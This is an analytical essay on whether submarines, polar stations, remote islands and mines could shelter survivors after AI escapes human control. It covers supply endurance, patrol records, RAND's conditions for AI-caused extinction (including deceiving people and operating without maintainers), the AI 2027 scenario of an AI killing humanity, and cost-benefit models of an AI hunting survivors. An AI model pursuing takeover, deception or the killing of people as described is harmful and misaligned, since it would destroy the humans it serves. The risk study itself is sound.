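# Nuclear submarines, remote islands, polar stations and remote mines as refuges after a loss of control to AI

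## The four settings and how to judge them

A refuge is a place where a group of people could survive a global catastrophe and afterwards help rebuild. Most writing on the subject concerns refuges that someone would first have to build, such as bunkers or settlements on Mars. But some groups already live cut off from everybody else for other reasons, and the places that house them could serve as ready-made refuges. The catastrophe considered here is a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and humans can no longer stop or correct them. Four kinds of place are plausible candidates: ballistic missile submarines, Antarctic stations in winter, remote islands and remote mines.

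Nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) stay hidden under water on patrol so that their country can retaliate even if an enemy destroys everything on land. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (Turchin and Green, 2017) gives the crew of an American Ohio-class submarine as 155 and counts about 38 large SSBNs in the world's navies. Turchin and Green guessed that 35 to 70 nuclear submarines of all types are at sea at any moment, but navies keep the real figure secret.

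A few dozen Antarctic research stations stay open through the winter. Their winter crews include scientists and the staff who keep the station running, such as mechanics, electricians, a cook and usually a doctor. Most crews number in the tens, and the largest has between one and two hundred people. Darkness, cold and sea ice stop the ships and most flights for months, so the crews live on supplies that arrived in summer.

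Unlike the other settings, many remote islands have communities that include children and old people. Pitcairn, in the Pacific, has around 50 inhabitants and no airport, while Easter Island has thousands of people and an airport. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Turchin and Green, 2018) gives these figures and also describes Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean whose only residents are about 45 people at a scientific station. A return trip there by ship from Réunion, 3,000 km away, takes 28 days. Such places are isolated both because they are far away and because few ships have any reason to stop there.

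Remote mines are often in the Arctic or in desert. Each site has from under a hundred to more than a thousand workers, who typically fly in for a few weeks at a time and live in a camp. These mines are the least isolated of the four settings, because aircraft and trucks come and go constantly while they are running.

### What a refuge is for

A refuge has to keep its occupants alive, as a shelter does, and also equip them to recover from the catastrophe. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) reports that Switzerland has 300,000 communal bunkers stocked with four and a half months of food, which is a sensible plan if there is a country to come back to. Mount Weather, an American bunker for keeping the government running through a nuclear war, began as an all-male facility. That didn't make it a worse shelter, but it would have ruled it out as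 a refuge, whose occupants may have to found a population.

Beckstead describes building a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they will then have advantages that let them help civilisation recover when people outside could not do so alone. If millions of others also survive, with farms, tools and mechanics among them, a submarine crew adds very little to that recovery. Beckstead's definition of a refuge covers only places designed for the purpose, but the same three conditions would apply to ready-made ones.

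*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also notes that a population's survival to a given date does not show that it will last. It sets a higher standard, recovery, which requires continued biological existence, enough civilisational capacity and meaningful human agency. A group that survives only because an AI system tolerates it would meet the first condition but perhaps not the other two.

*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on space settlement, makes a distinction that applies equally to Antarctica. A station with regular deliveries can do its scientific work without being a refuge from the collapse of the world that supplies it. The paper also gives a simple measure of a settlement's value as insurance. If E is the irreversible loss of everybody on Earth, and q is the probability that the settlement carries on given E, then a settlement already in operation lowers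 the probability of losing all of humanity by Pr(E) × q. With invented figures of 1% for Pr(E) and 5% for q, the reduction is 0.05 percentage points. For a group on Earth, E has to mean the loss of everybody outside the group.

Because q is a conditional probability, a station's good safety record in ordinary years is poor evidence for it. q depends on how the station would fare in the year when its ships stop coming, possibly because the software and command systems it shares with everyone else have failed too. The paper adds that a colony completed after the catastrophe contributes nothing, which seems to be the best argument for looking at places that already exist.

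### From purpose-built to ready-made refuges

The economist Robin Hanson made an early case for small refuges in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007). He argued that if people differ little in their ability to withstand a disaster, it will either leave a great many alive or kill everyone, so a refuge would hardly ever make the difference. If they differ a lot, some disasters would leave close to the minimum number of survivors that humanity needs (he assumed 100), and a small protected group could prevent extinction. He imagined well-stocked secret rooms deep in a mine, whose occupants could watch the surface and block the entrance. The same condition applies to AI, so remote groups are only worth studying if a loss of control could affect a submarine crew differently from a city.

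In a 2007 paper that Beckstead quotes, Jason Matheny wrote that he knew of no self-sufficient, remote and permanently occupied refuge meant to protect humanity from a range of dangers. He made the case for refuges again in 2008, in an essay with Anders Sandberg and Milan Ćirković on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). They judged that refuges on Earth would probably cost less than refuges in space.

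Beckstead then listed existing, unintentional refuges, including government bunkers, private shelters, submarine crews and the more than 100 "largely uncontacted" peoples who prefer to be left alone. He meant the list largely as an objection, because every group that already serves as a refuge lowers the value of building a new one. He also thought that runaway AI would easily destroy any survivors. His list is nonetheless a starting point for studying ready-made refuges.

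Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra wrote in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2015), published in the same volume of *Futures*, that aquatic refuges had received "virtually no attention" and could use a separate analysis. Turchin and Green followed this suggestion in their paper on submarines. Their later paper on islands ends with a list of island-like places that deserve study, including Antarctic stations and mines, so all four settings had appeared in the literature by 2018, if only in passing.

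Baum and colleagues also drew up the fullest list of what a good refuge needs, with ten qualities:

- isolation from the catastrophe and its aftermath
- secrecy, as protection from outsiders afterwards
- self-sufficiency
- a continuous population, because nobody can predict the date of the catastrophe
- accessibility for people who are not yet inside
- desirability, so that people want to live there
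- pleasantness, so that they enjoy their time there
- monitoring of the outside world, which helps them decide when to leave
- a founder population large enough to repopulate the world
- resources for civilisation, such as seeds, tools and libraries

Ready-made refuges do well on the qualities that are hard to buy. They are always or nearly always occupied, and people already have a reason to be there, whether for pay, for science or because it is home. A single submarine spends much of its life in port, but a navy that keeps at least one boat on patrol always has a crew at sea. These refuges are weaker on self-sufficiency, founder population and resources for rebuilding, because no employer stocks a mine or a warship with what people would need to start a society. Of the four settings, only the submarine offers much secrecy.

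A refuge may not need geographical isolation. Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams studied China and Western Australia during the first two years of COVID-19 and concluded that both had served as refuges, as the Society for Risk Analysis reported in *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022). It is doubtful how far this extends to AI, because a closed border can stop a virus that travels with people but not hostile software already running on computers inside the border.

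### Surface independence and endurance

Baum and colleagues call surface independence the gold standard for refuges. It is the ability to live without air, water, food or energy from the Earth's surface, and they see three ways to get it: underground, under water or in space. A submerged nuclear submarine has it until its stored food runs out. The reactor supplies power, which the crew can use to split water for oxygen and desalinate seawater to drink. The sea carries off the waste heat, which is a problem for underground refuges. Turchin and Green give three months as the longest known time under water.

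The other settings hardly qualify. Turchin and Green place Antarctic bases among the refuges that are not surface independent. In their later paper, islands meet the standard only partly, because open water separates them from the mainland but anyone with a ship or an aircraft can reach them. A mine seems more promising because part of it is underground, where Hanson wanted his secret rooms, but a working mine gets its power and its fan-driven air from the surface, and its workers usually live there.

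This measure alone isn't enough to rank the settings. An islander who fishes and grows potatoes might survive for decades despite depending entirely on the surface, whereas a submarine crew needs almost nothing from it but has to return to port when the food runs out. Similarly, Turchin and Green assign islands to long but weak catastrophes, and submarines and bunkers to short and intense ones.

How long a group can live without any delivery from outside is its endurance. For a group that lives on stores, the calculation is short:

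T = the smallest value of S / (N × r), over all supplies

Each supply lasts T = S/(Nr) days, where S is the stock, N is the number of people and r is the amount each person uses per day. The refuge's endurance is the lowest T among food, fuel, medicines and other supplies, and the supply with that value is the binding constraint.

Suppose a station has 40 people, 36,000 kg of food and 120,000 litres of fuel. Each person uses 2 kg of food and 10 litres of fuel a day.

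| Stores | Food lasts | Fuel lasts | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they stand | 450 days | 300 days | 300 days |
| Twice the food | 900 days | 300 days | 300 days |
| A third more fuel | 450 days | 400 days | 400 days |
| Twice the fuel | 450 days | 600 days | 450 days |

Doubling the food would not let the crew stay longer, because the station runs out of heating fuel on day 300. Each extra day's worth of fuel would add a day, up to the point where food runs out first.

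At real sites, the use of some supplies does not fall in proportion to the number of people. If half the crew left the invented station, the food would last twice as long, but the building would need nearly as much heat, so it makes more sense to divide the heating fuel by the whole site's daily use. Some groups also produce part of what they consume. The fish they catch and the water they distill are subtracted from daily use, and a supply they replace as fast as they use it can be left out of the calculation while the nets and the still keep working.

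Turchin and Green did a version of this sum for an Ohio-class submarine. They supposed that its 24 missiles, 1,416 tonnes in all, were replaced with the same weight of supplies. At 5 kg per person per day, that would last 155 people 1,827 days, or five years. The 5 kg is an average covering food, medicines, clothing and spare parts, so it doesn't show which item would run out first. One candidate, mentioned elsewhere in their paper, is the chemicals that remove carbon dioxide from the air. A crew would need many tonnes of them for a stay of years.

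Machines as well as supplies can limit how long a refuge lasts. If the invented station's generator fails on day 200 and nobody can mend it, the station's endurance ends that day, however much is left in the tanks. Turchin and Green think a submarine could manage about five years at most without an overhaul in port, because of corrosion and marine growth on its hull. If they are right, carrying more food than their five-year store would not let the crew stay in the boat any longer.

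### Visibility and reach

If nobody were looking for the survivors, we could judge a refuge by its endurance alone. Hanson thought a refuge might have to be isolated, well defended or secret, though he was concerned about desperate people after its stores. An AI adversary could have better means of search than looters, including other people's archives and satellites. It helps to distinguish visibility from reach. Visibility is how easily an adversary can learn where a group is and that it is alive. Reach is the adversary's ability to harm the group once it has located it.

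In practice, judging a setting means asking whether its location is on record, whether sensors can detect that people are alive there, and whether the adversary can reach them.

An episode from the Second World War, which Turchin and Green mention in their paper on islands, shows why the answers can differ. German forces used remote islands in the Southern Ocean as secret bases, and the Allies later sent cruisers to Kerguelen to check whether Germans were hiding there. The Allies knew where Kerguelen was but couldn't tell from a distance whether it was occupied, so they had to send warships to find out, and they had enough to spare.

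With today's satellites, an adversary might not need a cruiser to check a refuge, but knowing who is in it is still different from knowing where it is or whether they are alive. A navy's files hold the names of a submarine's crew but not necessarily its present position. A mine leaves a long trail of permits, payrolls and flight bookings, but these wouldn't show whether anyone was still alive there a year after the last flight. Silence wouldn't necessarily protect the miners either, since an adversary with weapons to spare could strike every address on file without checking first.

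Turchin and Green suggest that a hostile AI might leave small groups in remote places alone if they pose no immediate risk to its interests, because finding and killing them would take too many resources. They add that the AI's calculation might change over time.

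## Which AI catastrophes would leave remote survivors

Whether a remote group would matter after a loss of control depends on more than its stores and its hiding place. Beckstead's three conditions have to hold together, so the chance that a refuge makes the difference is a product:

P(catastrophe) × P(occupants survive it) × P(they bring about a recovery that nobody else could)

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. With invented values of 10%, 20% and 5%, the product is 0.1%. Extra food or fuel hardly helps if the last factor is close to zero.

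Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to calculate the odds that AI kills off humanity. People in the field often give a "p(doom)" instead, their best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, but some mean human extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation. Even an agreed p(doom) would therefore not show how often remote groups would survive.

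### Too much damage or too little

Beckstead calls a catastrophe overkill if even the people in a refuge would die. He calls it underkill if enough people, skills and resources would survive outside the refuge for recovery not to depend on it. Earthquakes are one of his examples of underkill. Hanson had included them among the possible global catastrophes, assuming that ever larger ones are possible but ever less likely. Beckstead replied that rock can only take so much pressure before it breaks, which seems to limit earthquakes to a magnitude not much above 9.6. Chile had one of that size in 1960, and it was nowhere near a global catastrophe.

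He put runaway AI in the overkill class, together with alien invasion, because such a powerful hostile force would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors. He gave no other argument for this, and this one covers only what the AI could do. To kill the survivors, the AI would also need a reason to go after them and would have to keep working long enough to finish.

Turchin and Green thought Beckstead had drawn the useful range too narrowly, but they agreed with him about the worst kind of AI. Their 2017 paper on submarines lists malicious superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people and hostile to them) among the catastrophes that are always overkill. They were more hopeful about other catastrophes, and used asteroids to estimate how often a refuge might help. Asteroids 10 km across are about 30 times rarer than those 1 km across, and those 100 km across are about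 30 times rarer again. If only the 10 km impacts do the right amount of damage for a submarine to help, then roughly 97% of impacts are underkill, 3% fall in the useful range and 0.1% are overkill.

Turchin and Green called this a quick calculation and said some catastrophes do not follow such a pattern. An AI catastrophe is probably one of them. An asteroid does its damage once, but an adversary that wants everyone dead can look for survivors and strike again, so the number of survivors depends on when it stops.

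### Three kinds of adversary

Remote groups would face very different dangers depending on what the AI system did after it gained power. A pursuing adversary searches for the remaining humans to kill or capture them. An indifferent adversary holds power but ignores remote groups that do not hinder it. A failed adversary causes a catastrophe and then stops working, for instance because its power supply breaks down.

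| Adversary | Main danger to a remote group | What would help the group |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing | Search and attack | Low visibility, and a place beyond the adversary's reach |
| Indifferent | No more deliveries, and side effects of the AI's own projects | Local production of food and fuel |
| Failed | No more deliveries, and weapons that still work for a time | Enough endurance to outlast the danger |

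Beckstead's reason for calling runaway AI overkill applies only to the pursuing adversary.

In the same 2017 paper, Turchin and Green imagined a future with billions of networked robots, including self-driving cars, household robots and military drones, and a computer virus with elements of AI that makes them all attack people. The attack would end once the robots ran out of energy and nobody was making more. A military submarine could wait out the attack in a deep, remote part of the ocean. A submarine on patrol also spends much of its time cut off from the networks through which such a virus would spread.

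In their 2018 paper, Turchin and Green told a similar story in which a drone army never notices the people on a tropical island. A virus or a mistaken command could start the attack, which would last until the drones ran out of batteries, fuel, ammunition or something else they needed. If the island had no robots, nothing on it could be turned against the inhabitants. Turchin and Green complained that most AI researchers ignore such medium-term risks, although they had conceded in 2017 that most people in AI safety consider superintelligence more probable and more dangerous.

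These cases may well be "underkill", meaning that too many people would survive elsewhere for a refuge to make much difference. Turchin and Green point out that a catastrophe that killed 999 people in every 1,000 would still leave millions alive on land, far more than all the world's submarines could carry. If a submarine's crew mattered at all, it would be because they were organised and had working equipment while other survivors were scattered and injured. Despite his doubts, Beckstead thought this kind of coordination was one of the more promising things a refuge could offer.

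An AI that is indifferent to people is harder to outlast. A group may be able to wait two years for the drones to stop, but waiting won't help if the AI has its own power supply and doesn't intend to leave. The group would have to live permanently on what it could produce. The AI might also harm the group through unrelated projects, such as damming a strait or heating the atmosphere.

### What an AI would need in order to kill everyone

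In May 2025 the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. As Michael Vermeer explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American), they began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to.

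Nuclear weapons turned out to be the least threatening to remote groups. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, there would be too few to hit everyone directly or irradiate all usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. Vermeer expects some people would survive and could rebuild the species.

Deliberate heating of the planet would be much worse. Ordinary climate change would leave places to live, if only near the poles, but some industrial gases warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a few hundred megatons of them would leave nowhere on Earth where people could live. Even a submarine sheltering in cold, deep water would run out of food centuries before the air cooled. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe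 out humanity* (2025) reports that the team accepted this as a true extinction threat but found it unclear what AI would contribute to it.

Whether an engineered pandemic caused extinction would depend on what happened to isolated communities. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon judged that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone exposed. But some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood the danger, and to cause extinction the AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way. The team could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, but did not rule it out.

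Submarines and polar stations would probably be safer from such a disease than islands and mines. A submarine on patrol meets nobody, and an Antarctic station in midwinter may go months without a visitor, so both would probably miss the first wave without taking any precautions. Islanders would have to turn away ships and aircraft, as some islands did in 1918. At a mine that changes its workforce every few weeks, arriving workers could bring in the disease before anyone knew it existed. Beckstead concluded that infecting people in highly isolated places would take a special effort, though he thought somebody intent on killing everyone might manage it, perhaps with a disease that animals carry.

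Crews also lose this protection when their isolation ends. A submarine has to return to port for food and a polar station has to meet its relief ship, so by then the disease must have died out or the crews must have some way to avoid it. If it persists in animals or in the surviving population, a crew that was safe for six months may still catch it.

From the three threats, the team drew up four things that an AI would need:

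- the objective of causing human extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not notice what it is doing
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers

Vermeer writes that an AI without all four would fail to cause extinction. The team also recognised that a capable adversary might combine methods. The Sociable quotes them as saying that a pathogen would not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. They added that a much smaller humanity would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so the risk of extinction could remain high even after an attack that left enough people to carry on.

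### How long the adversary itself could last

The RAND study's most hopeful point for remote groups is that AI needs people to maintain its infrastructure. A pandemic that killed most people would also kill most of those who keep the electricity on, and the AI would still have to find and kill the communities that the disease had missed. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon concluded that the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". With the technology of 2025, an AI that killed nearly everyone would therefore probably stop working before it reached the last of these communities.

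An AI, like a refuge, can last only as long as its essential supplies. A data centre needs electricity, cooling and replacement parts, and it stops when any one of these runs out. A remote group with two years of food would outlast the last data centre able to direct a search if that centre shut down after one year, but would run out of food first if solar panels, a warehouse of spare parts and some repair robots kept the centre running for five.

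In 2026 people still operate and repair the power stations, grids and chip factories behind AI systems. To do without them, an AI would need machines that could replace a broken fan, make the new fan, refine the metal for it, and build and repair the robots. It would not need all of this on the day it attacked, as long as its stocks lasted until its machines had built the rest. With enough stocks, a fairly small number of capable robots might be sufficient. The RAND team's conclusion therefore holds for an AI that attacks before it has enough stocks and robots, but an AI capable of planning a global attack would presumably foresee this problem.

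The AI could keep its maintainers alive by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Billions of people might then survive. A winter crew in Antarctica might be among the last people outside the AI's control, but would no longer be among the last people on Earth. It is hard to see how a crew of 40, relying on a generator, could help everyone else.

### An AI in no hurry

Critics of the RAND study replied that it uses the wrong threshold, because taking control of a population doesn't usually require killing much of it. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of some nine million, surrendered. An AI might similarly gain control after showing what it could do, and could then kill people by any method and over any length of time. It would not need a pathogen that worked everywhere at once, because it could kill any island communities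 that escaped ten or even a thousand years later.

The reply weakens any hope that rests on the difficulty of killing everybody quickly. It also addresses the AI's need for human maintainers, since an AI in secure control could wait to kill anyone until it had enough robots to replace them. But the reply depends on that control being secure and staying so, which is a large assumption about a system that would still need human workers in its early years. Having plenty of time also wouldn't give the AI a reason to kill people in remote villages.

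*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a much-discussed scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, has a "slowdown" ending and a "race" ending. In the race ending, whose final part Vitalik Buterin quotes in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), an AI called Consensus-1 builds up its own industry before it kills anyone. For about three months it expands around human settlements and covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it finds the remaining humans too much of an impediment and kills most of them with biological weapons. Drones then kill the few survivors, such as "preppers in bunkers, sailors on submarines".

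Consensus-1 starts out close to an indifferent adversary and becomes a pursuing one when people get in its way. A remote group left undisturbed for the three months would have had no warning of the change. By then the AI also has its own factories and power supply, so it no longer needs human maintainers. Because it builds on the icecaps, its machines could be near an Antarctic station and able to reach it very easily.

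The passage is less informative about submarines because it doesn't explain how drones would find a submerged boat, which is the hard part. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but they describe the scenario as one of many possible futures and say their uncertainty increases substantially after 2026. Their ending shows that well-informed forecasters think an AI might plausibly try to kill the last survivors, but it includes no calculation of whether the attempt would succeed.

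Buterin disputes the ending on other grounds. He thinks death by biological weapons is far less certain than the scenario suggests, and he considers what would happen if both sides had the powers of advanced AI instead of just one. If people elsewhere could use those powers to defend themselves, the AI would be busy with stronger opponents and more likely to leave remote groups alone. Those groups would also be less important, because they would not be the only people left.

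### When pursuit is worth the cost

Turchin and Green's suggestion that a hostile AI might find remote groups too expensive to hunt resembles a point they make about ordinary war, in which reaching a remote island may cost more than ignoring it. The argument is easier to test as an inequality. A pursuing adversary that cares only about its own safety would attack a group if

C < p × H

where C is the cost of finding and reaching the group, p is the chance that the group will cause harm to the AI, and H is the size of that harm. C and H have to be in the same units, for example the amount of energy or machinery that the AI would lose.

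Suppose that reaching an island would take the AI 1,000 units of resources, and that the islanders have a 0.1% chance of destroying 500,000 units in the next ten years. The expected loss, p × H, is then 500 units. An attack would use twice as many resources as it would save on average, so the AI leaves the islanders alone.

But the cost is unlikely to stay at 1,000. An AI with a growing economy would have more drones, better sensors and bases closer to the island. If the cost halves every ten years and the danger from the islanders stays the same, the result soon changes:

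| Years after the AI takes control | Cost of reaching the island (C) | Expected harm from the islanders (p × H) | Is an attack worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | No |
| 10 | 500 | 500 | Break-even |
| 20 | 250 | 500 | Yes |
| 30 | 125 | 500 | Yes |

If the cost halves every d years, the group is safe for d × log₂(C / (p × H)) years, where C is the starting cost. Here that is 10 × log₂(2), or ten years. Because of the logarithm, the islanders would gain only another ten years by making themselves half as dangerous, for instance by giving up their radio and boats. To gain a century, they would have to become about a thousand times less dangerous.

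Unlimited time works against the group even if the cost never falls, because p depends on how far ahead the AI looks. If the chance of harm is a in any one year, the chance of harm at some point in n years is

p = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

With a at 0.01%, p is about 0.1% over ten years, 1% over a century and 9.5% over a thousand years. The expected harm rises from 500 units to about 5,000 and then to almost 48,000. If an attack used up 1,000 units, an AI that planned ten years ahead would spare the islanders, while one that planned a century ahead would have good reason to attack from the start.

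The AI might still delay the attack. Waiting for the first year would expose it to 50 units of expected harm (0.01% of 500,000), but if the resources needed for the attack halved every ten years, waiting would also save it about 67 units. That saving would shrink each year. After five years, another year's delay would save only about 47 units, less than the 50 units of expected harm, and the AI would attack. A long quiet period after a loss of control would therefore be poor evidence that an adversary was indifferent.

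The most doubtful assumption in these examples is that the harm the islanders could do, H, stays at 500,000 units. Forty people with hand tools might be a nuisance to an AI with a single data centre, but they would hardly matter to one with thousands of sites. If H halved every five years while C halved every ten, an attack that was not worthwhile at the start would become less worthwhile every year. The growth that lowers C would probably also lower H, so whether time favours the survivors depends on which falls faster, and nobody knows which will.

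An AI also wouldn't necessarily decide about each group separately. A search system that took 100,000 units of resources would make no sense for one island, but spread over 200 remote groups it would take 500 units per group. If the AI already had the satellites and drones for other purposes, the search could require almost no extra resources. A group's safety may therefore depend on how many others are hiding and on equipment the AI would have built anyway.

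A submarine is hard to find, but it also carries nuclear missiles. Both p and H are far larger for a crew that could destroy several data centres than for the crew of a polar station. An adversary might reasonably spend a thousand times more to find the submarine than to find the station, and might look for the submarine first. However, a single aircraft might be enough to kill the station's crew.

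The inequality also leaves out motives other than safety. The robots in *AI 2027* scan their victims' brains, and an AI that wanted something similar would have a reason to pursue even a harmless group. An AI that placed some value on human lives would have a reason to spare the same group, which could protect it indefinitely. An AI with the objective of causing extinction, the first item on the RAND team's list, would count any survivors as a failure, whatever they did. Giving up the radio and the boats might still make the islanders harder to notice, but looking harmless would not protect them.

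## How long a ballistic missile submarine could stay out

An adversary might look for a missile submarine before it looked for anyone else, so the crew would want to stay away from port for as long as possible. How long they could stay out depends on the submarine's machinery, the supplies the navy loaded before the boat sailed, and the crew themselves.

About 40 ballistic missile submarines are in service. The United States has 14, all Ohio-class, with eight to ten on patrol at any time, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*. Turchin and Green's total of 38 included 18 Ohio-class boats, but the US navy had already converted four of those to carry cruise missiles. A typical American patrol lasts three months, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, but breakdowns force some ageing boats back early, and others stay out longer because the boats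 in port need longer repairs.

| Country | SSBNs in service | Likely number at sea | Crew of one boat | Usual patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 8 to 10 | 155 | About 3 months |
| Russia | About 12 | Probably 1 or more | About 110 on the newest class | Not public |
| United Kingdom | 4 | At least 1 | 140 | 5 to 7 months in recent years |
| France | 4 | At least 1 | About 110 | About 10 weeks |
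| China | About 6 | Probably 1 or more | Probably over 100 | Not public |

The Russian and Chinese figures are the least certain, because neither navy publishes how many boats it has at sea. If each has one out, 12 to 14 boats are at sea on an ordinary day, with 1,700 to 2,000 people aboard. Most are American, and most are men.

### Patrols of two hundred days

The British attack submarine HMS Warspite spent 111 days submerged in 1982 and 1983, and the American missile submarine USS Pennsylvania finished a 140-day patrol in 2014. In 2017, Turchin and Green gave the longest known dive as three months, which was already too low.

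British patrols have become much longer. On the previous generation of British missile submarines they rarely exceeded 60 to 70 days, according to CND, which campaigns against nuclear weapons. Forces News reported one of 195 days in 2023 and one of 201 days in 2024. A boat that came home in March 2025 had been away for 204 days, and Navy Lookout's *Royal Navy Vanguard-class submarine comes home after breaking the record* (2025) notes that the last eight patrols had all exceeded five months. HMS Vanguard then stayed out for 205 days. HMS Vengeance broke that record in November 2026 with 217 days, according to Altman and Newdick's *This Is What Submarine HMS Vengeance Looks Like* (2026). Patrols are this long because there are too few working boats. UK Defence Journal explains that when one is stuck in a delayed refit, the others have to stay out longer.

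The Ministry of Defence doesn't confirm patrol lengths. Analysts worked out the 217 days from sightings of HMS Vengeance leaving on 12 April and returning on 15 November, according to Fakti.bg's *British Submarine Carrying Trident Missiles Sets Record*. The total therefore includes some time on the surface near the base.

Some crews may also have received supplies during their patrols. The Independent reported in 2024 that one boat was due to resupply at sea but had been unable to. UK Defence Journal called helicopter deliveries unlikely, because they would compromise a mission that depends on hiding. If the crews received no deliveries, British patrols have shown that a missile submarine can stay out for about 200 days when it sails with extra food.

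The attack submarine HMS Audacious spent 363 days away from its base, but the navy rotated its crew and carried out planned maintenance during that time (Royal Navy, 2023). Longer deployments like this one therefore aren't evidence of greater endurance.

### What keeps the crew alive

A submarine crew depends on supplies that shrink every day and on machines that can run for years but may break.

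Running out of reactor fuel would be the smallest of the crew's problems. The American navy refuels an Ohio-class boat once in its 42-year service life, so one load of fuel lasts about 19 years of operation. Wear in the pumps, valves and turbines could cut off the power much sooner. A diesel generator and a battery provide some backup, but the generator needs air from the surface.

Oxygen also depends on machinery. An adult uses roughly 0.84 kg a day, so a crew of 155 needs about 130 kg. The boat makes it by electrolysis, passing a current through purified water to split it into oxygen and hydrogen, and discharges the hydrogen into the sea. A day's supply takes only about 150 litres of water, so the crew won't run short of raw material. If the electrolysis plant fails, they can burn chlorate candles, which give off oxygen, but the supply of candles would soon run out.

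Fresh water comes from the sea as well. The boat either boils seawater and condenses the steam or forces the water through a fine membrane that blocks the salt. Scale builds up in the distilling equipment and membranes wear out, so the crew needs cleaning chemicals and spare parts.

Turchin and Green's concern about the chemicals that remove carbon dioxide applies to lithium hydroxide, which boats carry for emergencies and crews cannot renew. A person breathes out about 1 kg of carbon dioxide a day, and a kilogram of lithium hydroxide absorbs at most 0.92 kg. A crew of 155 relying on it alone would need more than 60 tonnes a year.

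But the main scrubbers on American and British nuclear submarines use a liquid amine that they can regenerate. The cool liquid takes up carbon dioxide from the air, heat drives the gas out again, and a compressor pushes it into the sea. The amine slowly breaks down and needs topping up, so the crew still depends on a stock, though a much smaller one than Turchin and Green supposed. A scrubber failure would be more urgent, because without the scrubbers or the emergency supply, the air in a submerged boat would become dangerous within a few days.

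The stock of spare parts also limits how long the machines last, because the crew can only replace what it has brought or can make. Turchin and Green suggest that a submarine refuge should carry metal 3-D printers and a larger stock of parts. The Sunday Post found in 2024 that British engineers, even with a dockyard to help, have had to take parts from other submarines, which a crew alone in the ocean couldn't do.

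Medical care depends on the medicine chest and on one or two trained people. American submarines usually carry a trained medic instead of a doctor. About one person in a thousand gets appendicitis each year, so a crew of 155 could expect roughly one case in five years. Antibiotics might cure it, but nobody could take the patient to a hospital. The crew of HMS Vengeance took vitamin D tablets because they had no sunlight, and Head Topics' *HMS Vengeance Crew Overcome Health Risks During Record 217-Day Patrol* also lists dermatitis, joint pain and irritation from raised carbon dioxide as risks. None of these problems would normally end a patrol, but the tablets would eventually run out.

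An unmodified submarine can stay out only as long as its food lasts, because food is the only essential that it uses in quantity and cannot make.

### Food on a boat already at sea

The designers of the British boats reportedly planned food storage for three to four months (Navy Leaders, *Royal Navy Nuclear Sub Sets 204-Day Patrol Record*, 2025), so ninety days is a cautious estimate for a boat with ordinary stores. On longer patrols, sailors stack extra provisions along the corridors and wherever else they fit, according to Popular Science's *Nuclear submarine returns from record-breaking 217 days underwater*. Fresh food lasts only two or three weeks, after which the crew eats tinned and frozen food.

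The crew can stretch the stock by eating less. If a boat left port t days ago with food for S days, and the crew now eats a fraction f of the normal ration, the rest lasts

T = (S − t) / f

For a boat that sailed with 90 days of food, the formula gives these results:

| Days since leaving port | Full ration | Two-thirds ration | Half ration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 days | 135 days | 180 days |
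| 45 | 45 days | 68 days | 90 days |
| 75 | 15 days | 23 days | 30 days |

How far into the patrol the catastrophe happens matters more than rationing. A crew halfway through its patrol could reach 90 days only by halving its meals, and a crew two weeks from home would have a month at most, even at half rations. Delaying rationing would also shorten the stay. Three weeks of full meals, while the officers tried to find out why messages had stopped, would use food that could have lasted six weeks at half rations.

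Months on half rations would do the crew real harm. If the normal ration provides 3,000 kcal a day and a fairly inactive sailor needs 2,200, half the ration leaves a daily shortfall of 700 kcal. Over 180 days, that is equivalent to about 16 kg of body fat. Many sailors could survive this, though the leaner ones would be in danger. The crew would also have to keep running a nuclear reactor while underfed.

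A British crew has had a mild version of this experience, though it still expected to return to a working port. LBC reported that during a patrol of more than six months, sailors were ordered to move as little as possible and hand in their sweets and chocolate for sharing. The boat's honesty shop closed for fear of hoarding. Medics aboard worried about fatigue and feared a "serious loss of life".

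The American fleet has an advantage because its boats leave at different times. If ten boats sailed at even intervals over a 90-day cycle, the latest to leave would always have at least 81 days of food. On half rations, that food would last more than five months. Britain usually has just one boat at sea, and a catastrophe could come at the end of its patrol as easily as at the beginning.

### Replacing the missiles with stores

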